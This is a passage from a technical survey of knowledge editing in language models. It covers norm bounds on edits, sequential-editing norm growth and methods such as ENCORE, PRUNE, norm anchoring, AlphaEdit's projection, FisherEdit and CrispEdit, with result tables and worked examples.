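An edit this small can vanish through rounding when the editor adds it permanently to the weights. A norm of 0.003 spread evenly over 451,000 entries comes to about 0.0000045 per entry. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so most weights of that size would round back to their old values after the update. Keeping the adapter separate, or storing the edited matrix with 32-bit numbers, avoids this. An editor should test the model in the form people will use.

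### Shrinking or capping

Wang and colleagues say they clip A and B to satisfy the bound, but they don't explain how. Shrinking the whole matrix is the more natural reading, because it gives the nearest matrix that satisfies a Frobenius bound. But "clipping" can also mean capping each entry, as in constrained fine-tuning. The two methods have different effects, shown here for the example matrix, assuming a cap of 0.003 on each entry.

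| Largest possible value | Shrink A and B to a squared norm of 0.003 | Cap each entry of A and B at 0.003 |
|---|---|---|
| Squared norm of A | 0.003 | 0.0074 |
| Squared norm of B | 0.003 | 0.0198 |
| Norm of BA | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Single entry of BA | 0.003 | 0.000036 |

A cap of 0.003 would not enforce the stated bound. Guaranteeing it for this matrix would require a cap of about 0.0019 for A and 0.0012 for B, and these values change with matrix size and sparsity. Capping would prevent any single weight from moving far but allow an update with four times the norm, whereas shrinking allows a few large changes as long as the rest are small.

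Capping also makes all entries of A that exceed the cap equal, even if one was ten times as large as another, so the update responds to keys in a different direction. Anyone who reimplements RoseLoRA can check which version they have by recording ‖A‖² and ‖B‖² after every step.

### RoseLoRA's editing results

Wang and colleagues tested RoseLoRA on LLaMA-7b-chat with four sets of edits. The table gives edit success, which here includes rewordings of the edited fact, followed by locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay the same. AdaLoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the rank of each update during training.

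| Method | Recent WikiData facts | Counterfactual WikiData facts | WikiBio (biographies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-L | 71.2 / 63.7 | 51.1 / 62.5 | 66.3 / 60.1 |
| AdaLoRA | 65.6 / 55.8 | 72.1 / 66.8 | 97.0 / 57.9 |
| ROME | 85.1 / 66.2 | 83.2 / 65.4 | 95.1 / 47.0 |
| MEMIT | 85.3 / 64.8 | 83.4 / 63.7 | 94.3 / 51.6 |
| RoseLoRA | 98.4 / 83.4 | 99.4 / 90.9 | 99.5 / 92.5 |

RoseLoRA had the best edit success and locality on all three. This matters because a tighter limit usually improves locality but lowers edit success. RoseLoRA also had the highest portability, with 54.3 on the recent facts, compared with 48.7 for FT-L and 37.5 for ROME. On the counterfactual facts, its portability was only slightly higher than AdaLoRA's, at 57.2 compared with 55.2.

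It is unclear how much of this is due to the norm bound, because Wang and colleagues did not run RoseLoRA without clipping, or with clipping but without pruning. The closest comparison is with AdaLoRA, whose updates are low-rank but dense. However, the scores for all the other methods come from an earlier study, so differences in training settings could explain part of the gap. RoseLoRA also changes three kinds of feed-forward matrix, while ROME changes one matrix in one layer.

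The results on the fourth set of edits, zsRE, can't be used to compare the methods. RoseLoRA scored 100 on edit success and 92.5 on locality, but the rows for the other four methods exactly repeat their scores on the counterfactual WikiData facts. The averages in the table don't match these repeated scores. ROME's scores average 61.3, but the table gives 58.2. For FT-L, the figures are 51.8 and 54.6. Most likely, someone copied the wrong rows but kept the right averages. The scores on the other datasets may well be correct, but it would be safer to check them against the original study, *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, before relying on them.

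The results show that a very sparse and apparently very small update can make an edit succeed. Testing whether the small norm protects the other facts would require four runs with the same data and settings, one with both the sparsity and norm limits, two with only one of them, and one with neither.

### Choosing the bound

No value of δ works for every model. Meng and colleagues chose a cap of 0.0005 for GPT-2 XL and 0.00005 for GPT-J, even though they edited the same layer in both models with the same kind of facts. How well the cap protects unrelated knowledge also varies between models. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024) ranks seven editing methods by locality, and FT-L came in the middle on Llama2-7B and last on Mistral-v0.3-7B.

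The editor therefore has to try several bounds on the model. A sensible starting point is the smallest norm that can produce the needed change, which is ‖r‖/‖k*‖ for a single layer. From there, the editor can halve the bound until the edit fails, and double it until it no longer affects the edit. The facts, the layer and the stopping rule should stay the same across these trials.

Zhu and colleagues report three points from such a sweep on BERT-Base, without the preliminary fine-tuning. They changed 32 facts by training the first block. Before the edit, the model answered 28.9% of the questions correctly. The last two columns combine the two accuracies in different ways.

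| Cap δ | Changed facts | Other facts | Average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.6% | 27.8% | 21.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.002 | 58.1% | 23.5% | 40.8 | 33.5 |
| 0.004 | 71.3% | 17.7% | 44.5 | 28.3 |

Raising the cap from 0.001 to 0.002 increased accuracy on the changed facts by 42.5 points and reduced it on the others by 4.3. Doubling the cap again added only 13.1 points on the changed facts and reduced accuracy on the others by 5.8. The average, which Zhu and colleagues used, is highest at the loosest cap, even though the model has by then lost almost two-fifths of its accuracy on other facts. The harmonic mean is highest at the middle cap, so an editor who relies on a single score leaves the most important choice to a formula.

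Plotting edit success against locality, with one point per bound, helps in choosing a bound. Both measures are needed because an edit that does nothing preserves all unrelated knowledge. For this reason, *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) treats locality as invalid when edit success is low. Generalisation needs a separate curve, since with FT+L an edit can score very well on success and locality and still fail on half of the rewordings.

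The same plot makes comparisons between methods fairer. *KLOD* presents its results as a choice of operating points, where higher locality comes with somewhat lower generalisation. If one paper reports a method at a tight setting and another at a loose one, the difference in their results may reflect the settings more than the methods. Comparing generalisation at equal locality, as in the tests on LLaDA, avoids this problem.

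An editor can pick a point on the curve by setting a limit on damage in advance and taking the most successful edit within that limit. Wang, Tian and colleagues used this kind of rule for PROSE. They rejected every setting that preserved less than 87% of the correct predictions they wanted to protect, ranked the rest mainly by how many wrong verdicts each one safely repaired, and broke ties in favor of the smaller norm budget.

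The sweep and the final test should use different facts, because the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. Meng and colleagues chose among three caps with 50 CounterFact records, then tested the chosen cap on 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. With 50 records, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so small differences between neighbouring bounds mean little.

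## Holding the bounds over thousands of edits

When someone edits the same model repeatedly, each update adds to the earlier ones, so the total change can keep growing and damage the model's unrelated knowledge even if every edit is bounded.

Suppose each of N updates has Frobenius norm ε, and the average cosine between two of them, written out as long vectors, is c. The norm of the sum is then

ε √(N + N(N − 1)c).

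For 10,000 edits, this gives 100ε if the updates are unrelated (c = 0) and 10,000ε if they are identical (c = 1). Even a slight similarity, with an average cosine of 0.01, gives about 1,005ε, roughly ten times the total for unrelated updates.

Limits on the rank and sparsity of each edit also stop constraining the total change as edits accumulate. If the smaller dimension of W is 4,096, then 1,024 rank-four updates can add up to a full-rank change. If each edit alters a random 1% of the weights, 100 edits alter 63% of them and 500 edits alter 99%.

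An editor can store the original matrix and limit the total distance from it, but repeated edits eventually use up that limit. For a matrix of norm 134, a limit of 10% allows about 720 edits of norm 0.5 if their directions are unrelated, or 26 if they all point the same way.

Real edits fall between these extremes. In *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) edited Llama-2 7B one fact at a time and recorded the spectral norm of the summed update in one layer.

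| Method | 10 edits | 50 edits | 100 edits | 200 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 7.3 | 11.4 | 15.6 | 57.6 |
| MEMIT | 7.5 | 15.6 | 23.4 | 935 |
| MEND | 14.1 | 75.5 | 127.9 | 191.0 |

Between 10 and 100 edits, MEND's total grew ninefold, almost as fast as if it had made the same update each time, while ROME's only doubled. MEMIT's individual updates were also growing, because its jump to 935 is too large for repetition alone to explain. To add that much, the second hundred updates must have had an average spectral norm of at least 9.1, more than the first ten produced together.

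### Why the edited matrix keeps growing

Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, made 2,000 edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with ROME, MEMIT, MEND and PMET, a relative of MEMIT. The norm of the edited matrices rose under all four methods, although an update can in principle shrink a matrix by cancelling part of what is there. The norm also rose in Llama-2 7B under continued pretraining, full fine-tuning and LoRA. They suspect that growth during training is harmless because all the matrices grow together, whereas an editor enlarges only a few.

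Some growth is to be expected. If an update is unrelated to W, the squared norms simply add, so the matrix grows slowly. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why it can grow much faster. Their starting point is the minimum-norm edit, which replaces the old output v_old for a key k with the target v_new and leaves W's response to every direction at right angles to k unchanged. The part of W that responds to k has a squared norm of ‖v_old‖²/‖k‖² before the edit and ‖v_new‖²/‖k‖² after it, so

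‖Wₙ‖² = ‖Wₙ₋₁‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

This step is exact. The matrix grows whenever the target is longer than the output it replaces. The next step uses three regularities that Liu and colleagues measured during sequential editing:

- The length of the keys hardly varies, so 1/‖k‖² is roughly a constant K.
- The average of ‖v_old‖² rises linearly with ‖W‖², with slope s_old.
- The average of ‖v_new‖² also rises linearly with ‖W‖², with a steeper slope s_new.

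The expected squared norm then changes by a constant factor per edit, apart from an added constant:

R = 1 + K(s_new − s_old).

Since R is greater than one, the matrix's norm grows exponentially. Edits increase the norm, and a larger norm leads the search for v_new to longer targets, which increase the norm further. With R = 1.001, and ignoring the added constant, the norm is 1.6 times its original value after 1,000 edits and 12 times after 5,000.

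The result depends on those measurements, because the mathematics does not require s_new to exceed s_old, and a linear fit may not hold outside the observed range. The derivation also treats all key directions alike, as if ROME's matrix C were the identity. For other choices of C, the same argument applies to a weighted norm of W, not to the Frobenius norm. Still, when Liu and colleagues edited Llama-3 and GPT-J with MEMIT, the logarithm of the measured norm rose almost linearly, as the theory predicts.

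### How growth damages the model

In Llama-3-8B, the final vector is the sum of 65 terms, one for the starting vector and two for each of the 32 layers. If an edited matrix grows, its block's output also grows and makes up more of the sum.

Gupta and colleagues used MEMIT and AlphaEdit separately to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to layers 4 to 8, in batches of 100. MEMIT increased the norms of the edited matrices more than tenfold, and AlphaEdit doubled them. They then ran 30,000 Wikipedia passages through the models and calculated the norm of each block's output as a share of the sum across all blocks. Layer 8's share rose from 1% before editing to 7% after AlphaEdit and almost 40% after MEMIT. The edited layers together accounted for 85% of the total after MEMIT.

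Transformers rescale vectors to a standard length between blocks, but this does not restore the balance between the edited layer and the rest of the model. Suppose the edited layer contributes (1, 0) and everything else contributes (0, 10). Scaled to length one, the sum is (0.10, 0.995). If the edited layer's output becomes 40 times as long, the scaled sum is (0.97, 0.24), so the contribution from the rest of the model shrinks by about three-quarters.

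Later layers also receive inputs unlike those they were trained on. In the study of norm growth, Gupta and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell which of two layers of the unedited GPT-2 XL a vector came from, and the classifiers were almost always right. After 2,000 ROME edits, the same classifiers assigned many vectors from layers after the edited one to the wrong layer.

The norm and the loss of ability both increase with the number of edits, so these observations don't prove that the growing norm causes the loss. Better evidence comes from limiting the norm and testing whether the model keeps its abilities.

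### A penalty on every step

ENCORE, the method that Gupta and colleagues propose, makes two changes to MEMIT. The first adds a Frobenius penalty to the calculation of the update, which still has a closed form:

ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (λₚK₀K₀ᵀ + K₁K₁ᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹.

R again holds the needed changes in output, K₁ the keys of the new facts and K₀ the keys of ordinary text, and λₚ weights the old facts. The new term is λₙI, where I is the identity matrix. Without it, MEMIT can make very large changes in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, because the objective barely penalizes them.

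A two-dimensional example shows the penalty's benefits and drawbacks. Suppose the two coordinates of ordinary keys have mean squares of 4 and 0.01, and the edit raises the output for the key (1, 0.1) by exactly 1. As in the earlier example for ROME, disturbance means the average squared change in output on ordinary text.

| Penalty λₙ | Update | Norm | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.20, 8.00) | 8.00 | 0.80 |
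| 0.1 | (0.73, 2.71) | 2.81 | 2.20 |
| 1 | (0.95, 0.47) | 1.06 | 3.63 |

The penalty shrinks the update by moving it into directions that ordinary text uses heavily. Each edit therefore does more harm at first, but the matrix grows more slowly.

The second change is to stop the search for the target output earlier. MEMIT usually searches until the new answer has a probability of 95 to 100%. ENCORE stops once the new answer is the top prediction in all the contexts used for the search, or a few steps later. On Llama-3-8B, MEMIT alone gave edited facts an average probability of 0.77, compared with 0.49 for facts the original model already knew. Early stopping reduced the average for edited facts to 0.41 and cut the time per edit from 8.7 to 3.3 seconds.

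The table shows CounterFact scores after 10,000 edits, with generation entropy, which is low for repetitive text, in the last column.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality | Overall | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 49.7 | 49.3 | 51.3 | 50.1 | 373 |
| Llama-3-8B | + early stopping | 65.8 | 57.6 | 50.3 | 57.2 | 561 |
| Llama-3-8B | + penalty | 85.7 | 77.1 | 58.5 | 71.9 | 367 |
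| Llama-3-8B | ENCORE (both) | 88.8 | 78.2 | 60.1 | 73.7 | 524 |
| Llama-2-7B | MEMIT | 81.0 | 64.7 | 61.0 | 67.9 | 443 |
| Llama-2-7B | + early stopping | 88.4 | 70.8 | 65.9 | 73.9 | 542 |
| Llama-2-7B | + penalty | 90.9 | 81.3 | 59.7 | 74.9 | 540 |
| Llama-2-7B | ENCORE (both) | 92.6 | 82.6 | 60.4 | 76.0 | 560 |

MEMIT's row for Llama-3 shows a broken model, since a model that no longer distinguishes the old answer from the new one gets about 50 on each of the first three scores. The penalty by itself made the edits work again, but only early stopping made the text less repetitive. On Llama-2, which MEMIT had damaged less, the penalty slightly lowered locality.

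Gupta and colleagues report that ENCORE preserved average performance on six general tasks through all 10,000 edits. Each task had only 100 examples, so a loss of several points on one of them could go unnoticed. Locality, however, fell from about 90% on the unedited Llama-3-8B to 60% with ENCORE, three-quarters of the way to the 50% expected by chance.

The penalty did not help every editor. AlphaEdit already includes one, and its matrices grew anyway. On Llama-2-7B, the best non-zero penalty lowered the overall score of EMMET, a batch version of ROME, from 76.3 to 74.1 and did not improve general abilities. One likely reason is that EMMET must produce every needed change exactly, so the penalty can only affect which exact update is used, and none of those can be smaller than the minimum-norm edit.

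*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Preteepamornkul and colleagues, 2025), a later version of the study, tested the reverse by removing AlphaEdit's own penalty. After 10,000 edits, every score on both Llama models was zero, and Llama-3-8B wrote nothing but exclamation marks. Uncontrolled norm growth could explain this collapse, but the equation may instead have failed numerically before growth had time to matter. A batch of 100 keys covers only 100 of the matrix's thousands of input directions, so without the penalty most of AlphaEdit's update is undetermined.

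ENCORE also limits the wrong quantity for a very long run, because it penalises the size of each update measured from the matrix left by the previous batch. The total change can therefore keep growing even when each update is small. To penalise the distance from the original matrix W_orig, the editor would have to subtract λₙ(W − W_orig) from R K₁ᵀ before multiplying by the inverse. This term would pull the matrix slightly back towards W_orig at every step, which would also weaken old edits.

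### Compressing the largest singular values

PRUNE, by Ma and colleagues, works on the sum directly. The editor subtracts the original matrix from the edited one, takes the singular value decomposition of the difference, and compresses every singular value σ that exceeds the largest singular value σ_max of the original matrix:

new σ = σ_max + logₐ(σ/σ_max).

The base a sets the strength of the compression. With a = 2 and σ_max = 16, a singular value of 64 becomes 18 and one of 1,024 becomes 22, while values of 16 or less stay the same. In the main experiments, Ma and colleagues applied the compression once, after the last edit.

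They justify this with the condition number of the edited matrix, its largest singular value divided by its smallest. They prove an upper bound on how far a key would have to move for the matrix to keep returning the old output, and the bound loosens as the condition number rises. A looser bound allows for more damage but doesn't show that any occurs. The smallest singular value hardly changed during editing, so the rise in the condition number mostly reflects growth in the spectral norm.

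PRUNE helped considerably in runs of up to a few hundred edits. After 100 single MEMIT edits, Llama-2 7B scored close to zero on general tasks without PRUNE and near its original level with it. For ROME edits that changed the definitions of 200 concepts, PRUNE raised edit success from 10% to 36% and locality from 5% to 47%. It only delayed MEND's collapse from about 10 edits to about 20.

The benefit disappeared over longer runs. In Gupta and colleagues' later tests, PRUNE scored 50.0 overall on Llama-3-8B after 10,000 edits, no better than MEMIT, and 60.6 on Llama-2-7B, worse than MEMIT. But PRUNE with early stopping reached 78.2 on Llama-3-8B, the highest overall score for that model in the study. Adding ENCORE's penalty lowered the score to 71.4. Stopping the search early may matter more than the choice of norm control, at least on Llama-3-8B.

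### Do the largest singular values hold the edits?

Ma and colleagues argue that compression is safe because the largest singular values carry redundant information from overfitting to the edits. A result in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this. To undo malicious edits without access to the original weights, the team deleted the strongest singular directions of the edited matrix. The table shows the results for 310 single ROME edits, each made in a fresh copy of the model. The first figure is the share of edits that survived, and the second is the share of prompts on which the model returned to its original prediction.

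| Directions removed | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1% | 100% / 1% |
| 1 | 7% / 87% | 61% / 32% | 95% / 5% | 63% / 32% |
| 5 | 2% / 91% | 3% / 77% | 20% / 67% | 34% / 57% |
| 15 | 1% / 94% | 2% / 79% | 6% / 80% | 25% / 63% |

On GPT-2 XL, the strongest direction was almost identical to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the update. On Llama-3-8B, the similarity was only about 0.20, and the edit was spread over several strong directions. Deleting directions brought back the original predictions, so the deletions had not merely broken the model.

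Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, went further and reversed some edits while keeping others. They learned a factor between 0 and 1 to scale each entry of the strongest singular vectors. In a test with ROME on GPT-2 XL, this selective method preserved the model's answers on 74% of the edits meant to be kept, compared with 21% when those vectors were deleted outright. If individual edits can be separated within the strongest vectors, those vectors contain specific facts. This agrees with Li and Chu's finding that an update can keep working when only its strongest singular vectors remain.

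The two sets of results are compatible, but Ma and colleagues' explanation needs correcting. PRUNE never deletes a direction. In the example above, it shrinks a singular value from 64 to 18, which is still larger than any singular value of the original matrix. Edits still work after this shrinking because they are usually stronger than necessary, as the success of early stopping shows. The redundancy is in the excess length along the strongest directions rather than in the information they carry.

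The experiments also decomposed different matrices. Youssef and colleagues used the whole edited matrix after one edit, whereas PRUNE uses the sum of many updates, whose strongest directions partly reflect what the edits have in common. Applying both operations to the same few hundred edits would show how far the edits can be compressed before they fail.

### Anchoring the target outputs

Liu and colleagues try to break the feedback where it starts, in the length of the target output. Before editing, they compute targets for 1,000 sample facts on the original model and take the root mean square of their lengths, τ. During editing, they rescale every new target to this length and keep its direction:

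v_new ← τ v_new / ‖v_new‖.

With a fixed target length, s_new is zero, so the growth factor becomes 1 − K s_old, which is below one in their measurements. The squared norm of the matrix then approaches a fixed level, at which old outputs are on average as long as the targets that replace them. Above that level, an average edit shrinks the matrix. Capping the change v_new − v_old would not have this effect, because outputs could still grow with each edit. With a cap of 1, an output of length 10 could be replaced by one of length 11, and then by one of length 12.

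Liu and colleagues added this to AlphaEdit and made all 20,877 CounterFact edits one at a time.

| Model | Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | unedited | 7.2 | 9.4 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.3 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit, anchored | 98.0 | 82.7 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | unedited | 12.6 | 15.3 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.6 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
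| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit, anchored | 90.4 | 55.1 | 73.2 |
| GPT-J | unedited | 15.1 | 17.6 | 83.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7 | 54.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit, anchored | 98.7 | 90.7 | 60.8 |

Anchoring has little effect on single edits. In 1,000 independent edits to Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit's success rate was 98% without it and 99% with it, and locality differed by 0.2 points. The exact value of τ also has little effect. Estimating it from unusually short or long targets changed the overall score after 4,000 edits by less than one point.

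Anchoring also made the order of the edits matter less. After 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit's overall score was 81.8 in the usual order and 54.7 when the edits that needed the largest updates came first. With anchoring, the corresponding scores were 86.3 and 87.7.

MEMIT still degraded with a stable norm, however. On Llama-3-8B, its overall score fell to 60 or below after 400 single edits, and anchoring only postponed this to about 1,500. AlphaEdit reached the same threshold after 4,000 edits without anchoring, but had not reached it by the end of the data with anchoring. Something other than the norm must explain the difference between the two methods, most likely AlphaEdit's protection of directions that existing knowledge uses. A matrix can keep the same norm while its contents change completely, and even the anchored AlphaEdit lost 13 to 29 points of locality.

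Liu and colleagues also tested ENCORE on a stream of 32,541 real changes to Wikidata, one fact at a time. It collapsed after about 25,000 edits and finished with an average score of 3.8%, while an anchored version finished with 63.5%. This fits the argument that limiting each step is not enough. But ENCORE's developers had tuned it for batches of 100 and for less than half as many edits, so a stronger penalty might have lasted longer.

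Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LyapLock*, leave the norm alone and put the limit on the damage. They measure the preservation loss ‖WK₀ − V₀‖², where V₀ holds the original outputs for the keys of ordinary text, and require its average over all T editing steps to stay below a threshold:

(1/T) Σ ‖W(t)K₀ − V₀‖² ≤ D.

Future edits are unknown, so the method keeps a running score of how far the loss has exceeded D. The higher the score, the more the next update prioritizes preserving old knowledge. Because V₀ comes from the original model, errors cannot build up unnoticed, as they can when each step is compared only with the previous one.

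In Wang and colleagues' own tests, LyapLock averaged 94.4% edit success after 10,000 edits, against 82.5% for the best earlier method. Liu and colleagues measured only 37.4% edit success for it on Llama-3-8B, with 70.4% locality, but they had no official settings for their main models. A bound of this kind allows both outcomes, because a tight D protects old knowledge by blocking new facts. An editor therefore still has to choose D by testing, as with δ for a single edit.

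## Weighting the limit by how much each weight or direction matters

A norm bound treats all weights alike, although a model's other predictions depend far more on some weights than on others. An editing method could instead restrict changes most in the weights or directions that matter most to other knowledge. This requires estimating importance from sample text, which a plain norm limit doesn't need, so weighting is worthwhile only if it protects noticeably more of that knowledge.

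### How AlphaEdit's projection works

AlphaEdit uses the simplest kind of weighting, which blocks some directions completely and leaves the others open. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, construct the restriction in four steps:

1. They run 100,000 samples from Wikipedia through the model and collect the keys that enter W as the columns of a matrix K₀.
2. They compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ, which is proportional to ROME's matrix C. Each eigenvalue measures how strongly the sampled keys use that direction.
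3. They discard the directions with eigenvalues above 0.01 and make the others the columns of a matrix U. The product P = UUᵀ keeps only the part of a vector that lies in these remaining directions.
4. They use ΔWP as the update instead of ΔW.

Suppose the remaining eigenvalues are exactly zero. Each remaining direction u then satisfies ‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0, so it is at right angles to every sampled key. P therefore turns all sampled keys into zero, and

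(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔW(PK₀) = WK₀.

The outputs for the sampled keys stay the same however large ΔW is, and so do the outputs for any combination of those keys.

AlphaEdit also has a norm penalty of strength λ. For a single fact, the update is

ΔW = r (Pk*)ᵀ / (‖Pk*‖² + λ).

For example, suppose the sampled keys use only the first two of three entries, and the edited key is (1, 1, 1). P keeps only the third entry, so without a penalty the update is r times the row (0, 0, 1). Without the projection, the smallest edit would be r times (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). The projection reduces the side effect on the sampled key (1, 0, 0) from r/3 to zero, but increases it on an unsampled key (0, 0, 1) from r/3 to r. With λ = 1, the edit makes half of the needed change. When edits are made in sequence, a further term penalises changes to the outputs for the keys of earlier edits, which form a matrix Kp.

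Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100. AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on edit success and 67.9% on locality, compared with 65.7% and 51.6% for MEMIT. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) obtained almost the same scores for AlphaEdit, 99.3% and 69.0%. In their longer runs, performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000.

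### Why the guarantee is only approximate

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that K₀K₀ᵀ typically has full rank, so ordinary text uses every direction at least a little. An exact projection would therefore leave no room for any edit, which is why Fang and colleagues use a cutoff and treat small eigenvalues as zero.

With a cutoff τ on the eigenvalues of the average of kkᵀ, the mean squared change in the sampled outputs is at most

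τ‖ΔW‖².

If τ is 0.01, a total update of norm 10 can shift a typical sampled output by up to 1, and an update of norm 100 can shift it by up to 10. The approximate projection therefore protects existing knowledge only while the update is small. Liu and colleagues measured this leakage on Llama-3-8B and found that it grew over the course of 2,000 edits and often exceeded MEMIT's.

The term for earlier edits also helps keep the update small. BetaEdit proves that protecting earlier keys reduces the norm of the total update if the individual updates do not work against each other. AlphaEdit's stability could therefore come from the projection, the norm penalty or the protection of earlier edits.

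### Switching the projection off

Yang and colleagues tried to separate these effects in sequential runs of about 1,000 edits on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Switching off the projection P hardly changed the scores at most penalty strengths. At the default cutoff, P leaves all but a few dozen of the 14,336 key directions open to edits, so it is close to the identity matrix and has almost no effect.

The strength of the penalty mattered far more. At λ = 0.00001, the size of each batch's update grew by many orders of magnitude during the run, even with the projection on. At 0.0001 it had large spikes, and from 0.001 upwards it stayed bounded.

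Yang and colleagues also strengthened the projection by lowering the cutoff. Locality rose, but edit success and generalisation fell sharply, because the blocked directions also carry part of the edited key. In the single-fact formula, if a stronger projection reduces ‖Pk*‖² from 4 to 1 while λ stays at 1, the edit makes 50% of the needed change instead of 80%.

Other results suggest that the projection can matter more than this. Fang and colleagues added it to MEMIT, PRUNE and RECT, and report that editing performance improved by 28% on average and general abilities by 43%. These editors lack AlphaEdit's norm penalty, so the projection may have helped them more.

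Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DOW-KE*, found a much milder trade-off. Their method adjusts the updates of all edited layers together to make the final answer more probable, and applies the projection throughout the search, so the open directions can make up for the blocked ones. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B with this projection alone, blocking the strongest key directions up to a set share of the eigenvalue total. When they raised that share from 40% to 70%, locality rose from 71.0% to 83.2% and generalisation fell from 97.1% to 95.3%, while edit success stayed above 99.8%. AlphaEdit's steep loss of edit success therefore seems to depend partly on how it computes the update.

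### FisherEdit's weighted penalty

Yang and colleagues' own method, FisherEdit, drops the projection and multiplies the penalty on each weight by its Fisher information, following the KL approximation described earlier. With K₁ for the new keys and R for the changes they need, it minimises

‖ΔWK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔWKp‖² + λ Σ Fᵢⱼ(ΔWᵢⱼ)².

Each row of ΔW affects only one entry of the output, so the editor can solve for the rows separately. If eᵢ is row i of R and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix with the Fisher values for that row, the solution is

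ΔWᵢ = eᵢK₁ᵀ (K₁K₁ᵀ + KpKpᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹.

Suppose one output must rise by 1 for the key (1, 1), and the two weights in its row have Fisher values of 9 and 1. If λ is very small, a uniform penalty gives the update (0.5, 0.5) and the Fisher penalty gives (0.1, 0.9). The Fisher update has a larger norm, 0.91 instead of 0.71, but its estimated disturbance is 0.45 instead of 1.25. In a row with Fisher values of 1 and 9, the Fisher update is (0.9, 0.1). Because rows of the update can point in different directions, even a single-fact edit usually has rank above one, so this method doesn't combine easily with a strict rank limit.

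Solving the formula directly would require inverting a 14,336 × 14,336 matrix for each of 4,096 rows. Yang and colleagues use an algebraic identity to replace each large matrix with a smaller one that has one row per new or earlier edit. This works well for 1,000 edits, but after 10,000 the smaller matrix would be nearly as large as the original. They leave longer runs to future work.

The table compares versions of the penalty on the same CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. "Without the top 1%" means the highest 1% of Fisher values were replaced with the median.

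| Method | Edit success | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 48.00 | 47.64 | 52.52 |
| Uniform penalty | 99.90 | 91.02 | 72.22 |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 0.001 | 99.90 | 90.77 | 74.95 |
| Fisher penalty | 99.90 | 90.92 | 75.68 |
| Fisher penalty without the top 1% | 99.49 | 90.87 | 74.03 |

A uniform norm penalty achieves most of what FisherEdit does, without any data about the knowledge to protect. It matches FisherEdit's edit success and provides 19.7 of the 23.2 points of locality that FisherEdit gains over MEMIT. Some of the improvement over MEMIT may come from protecting earlier edits, which MEMIT's original formula doesn't do.

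The Fisher values do seem to identify important weights. Random values lowered all three scores, and removing the top 1% lowered locality by 1.65 points, almost half of the advantage over the uniform penalty. But the size of that advantage is uncertain, because setting every Fisher value to 1 can also change the overall strength of the penalty. A fairer test would tune the uniform version separately. The 75.68 also comes from a single run. When Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with AlphaEdit on three shuffled orders of the edits, locality averaged 73.9 for FisherEdit and 73.8 for AlphaEdit. FisherEdit's lead in generalisation was more robust, at 2.5 points.

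The table also fits poorly with the claim that the projection contributes almost nothing. AlphaEdit at λ = 0.001, which combines the projection with a uniform penalty, scores 2.7 points higher on locality than the uniform penalty alone. The shuffled runs suggest that differences of this size may not be reliable, but someone who has already computed the projection has little reason to remove it.

### CrispEdit's low-curvature directions

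*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) also uses a projection, but chooses the directions by how sharply the loss on reference text curves along them. A direction heavily used in processing ordinary text can still be safe to edit if changes along it hardly affect the model's predictions.

For language models, CrispEdit's curvature matrix is equivalent to the Fisher information matrix. FisherEdit keeps only the diagonal of this matrix, while CrispEdit approximates the full matrix using two smaller matrices per layer. One is the average of kkᵀ over the keys k, and the other is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The estimated curvature for a pair of eigenvectors, one from the input matrix and one from the output matrix, is the product of their eigenvalues.

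Suppose an input direction has an eigenvalue of 4, and two output directions have eigenvalues of 2 and 0.001, so the products are 8 and 0.004. With a cutoff of 0.01, CrispEdit blocks the first pair and allows the second, whereas AlphaEdit blocks both because the input direction is heavily used. During fine-tuning, CrispEdit expresses each gradient in these directions, sets the high-curvature entries to zero and converts the result back to the original coordinates.

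Ikram and colleagues prove that, within one layer, the zero-curvature directions include every direction that AlphaEdit's exact projection would allow. They conclude that AlphaEdit is too restrictive, but the proof does not apply to AlphaEdit at its default cutoff, where the projection blocks very little.

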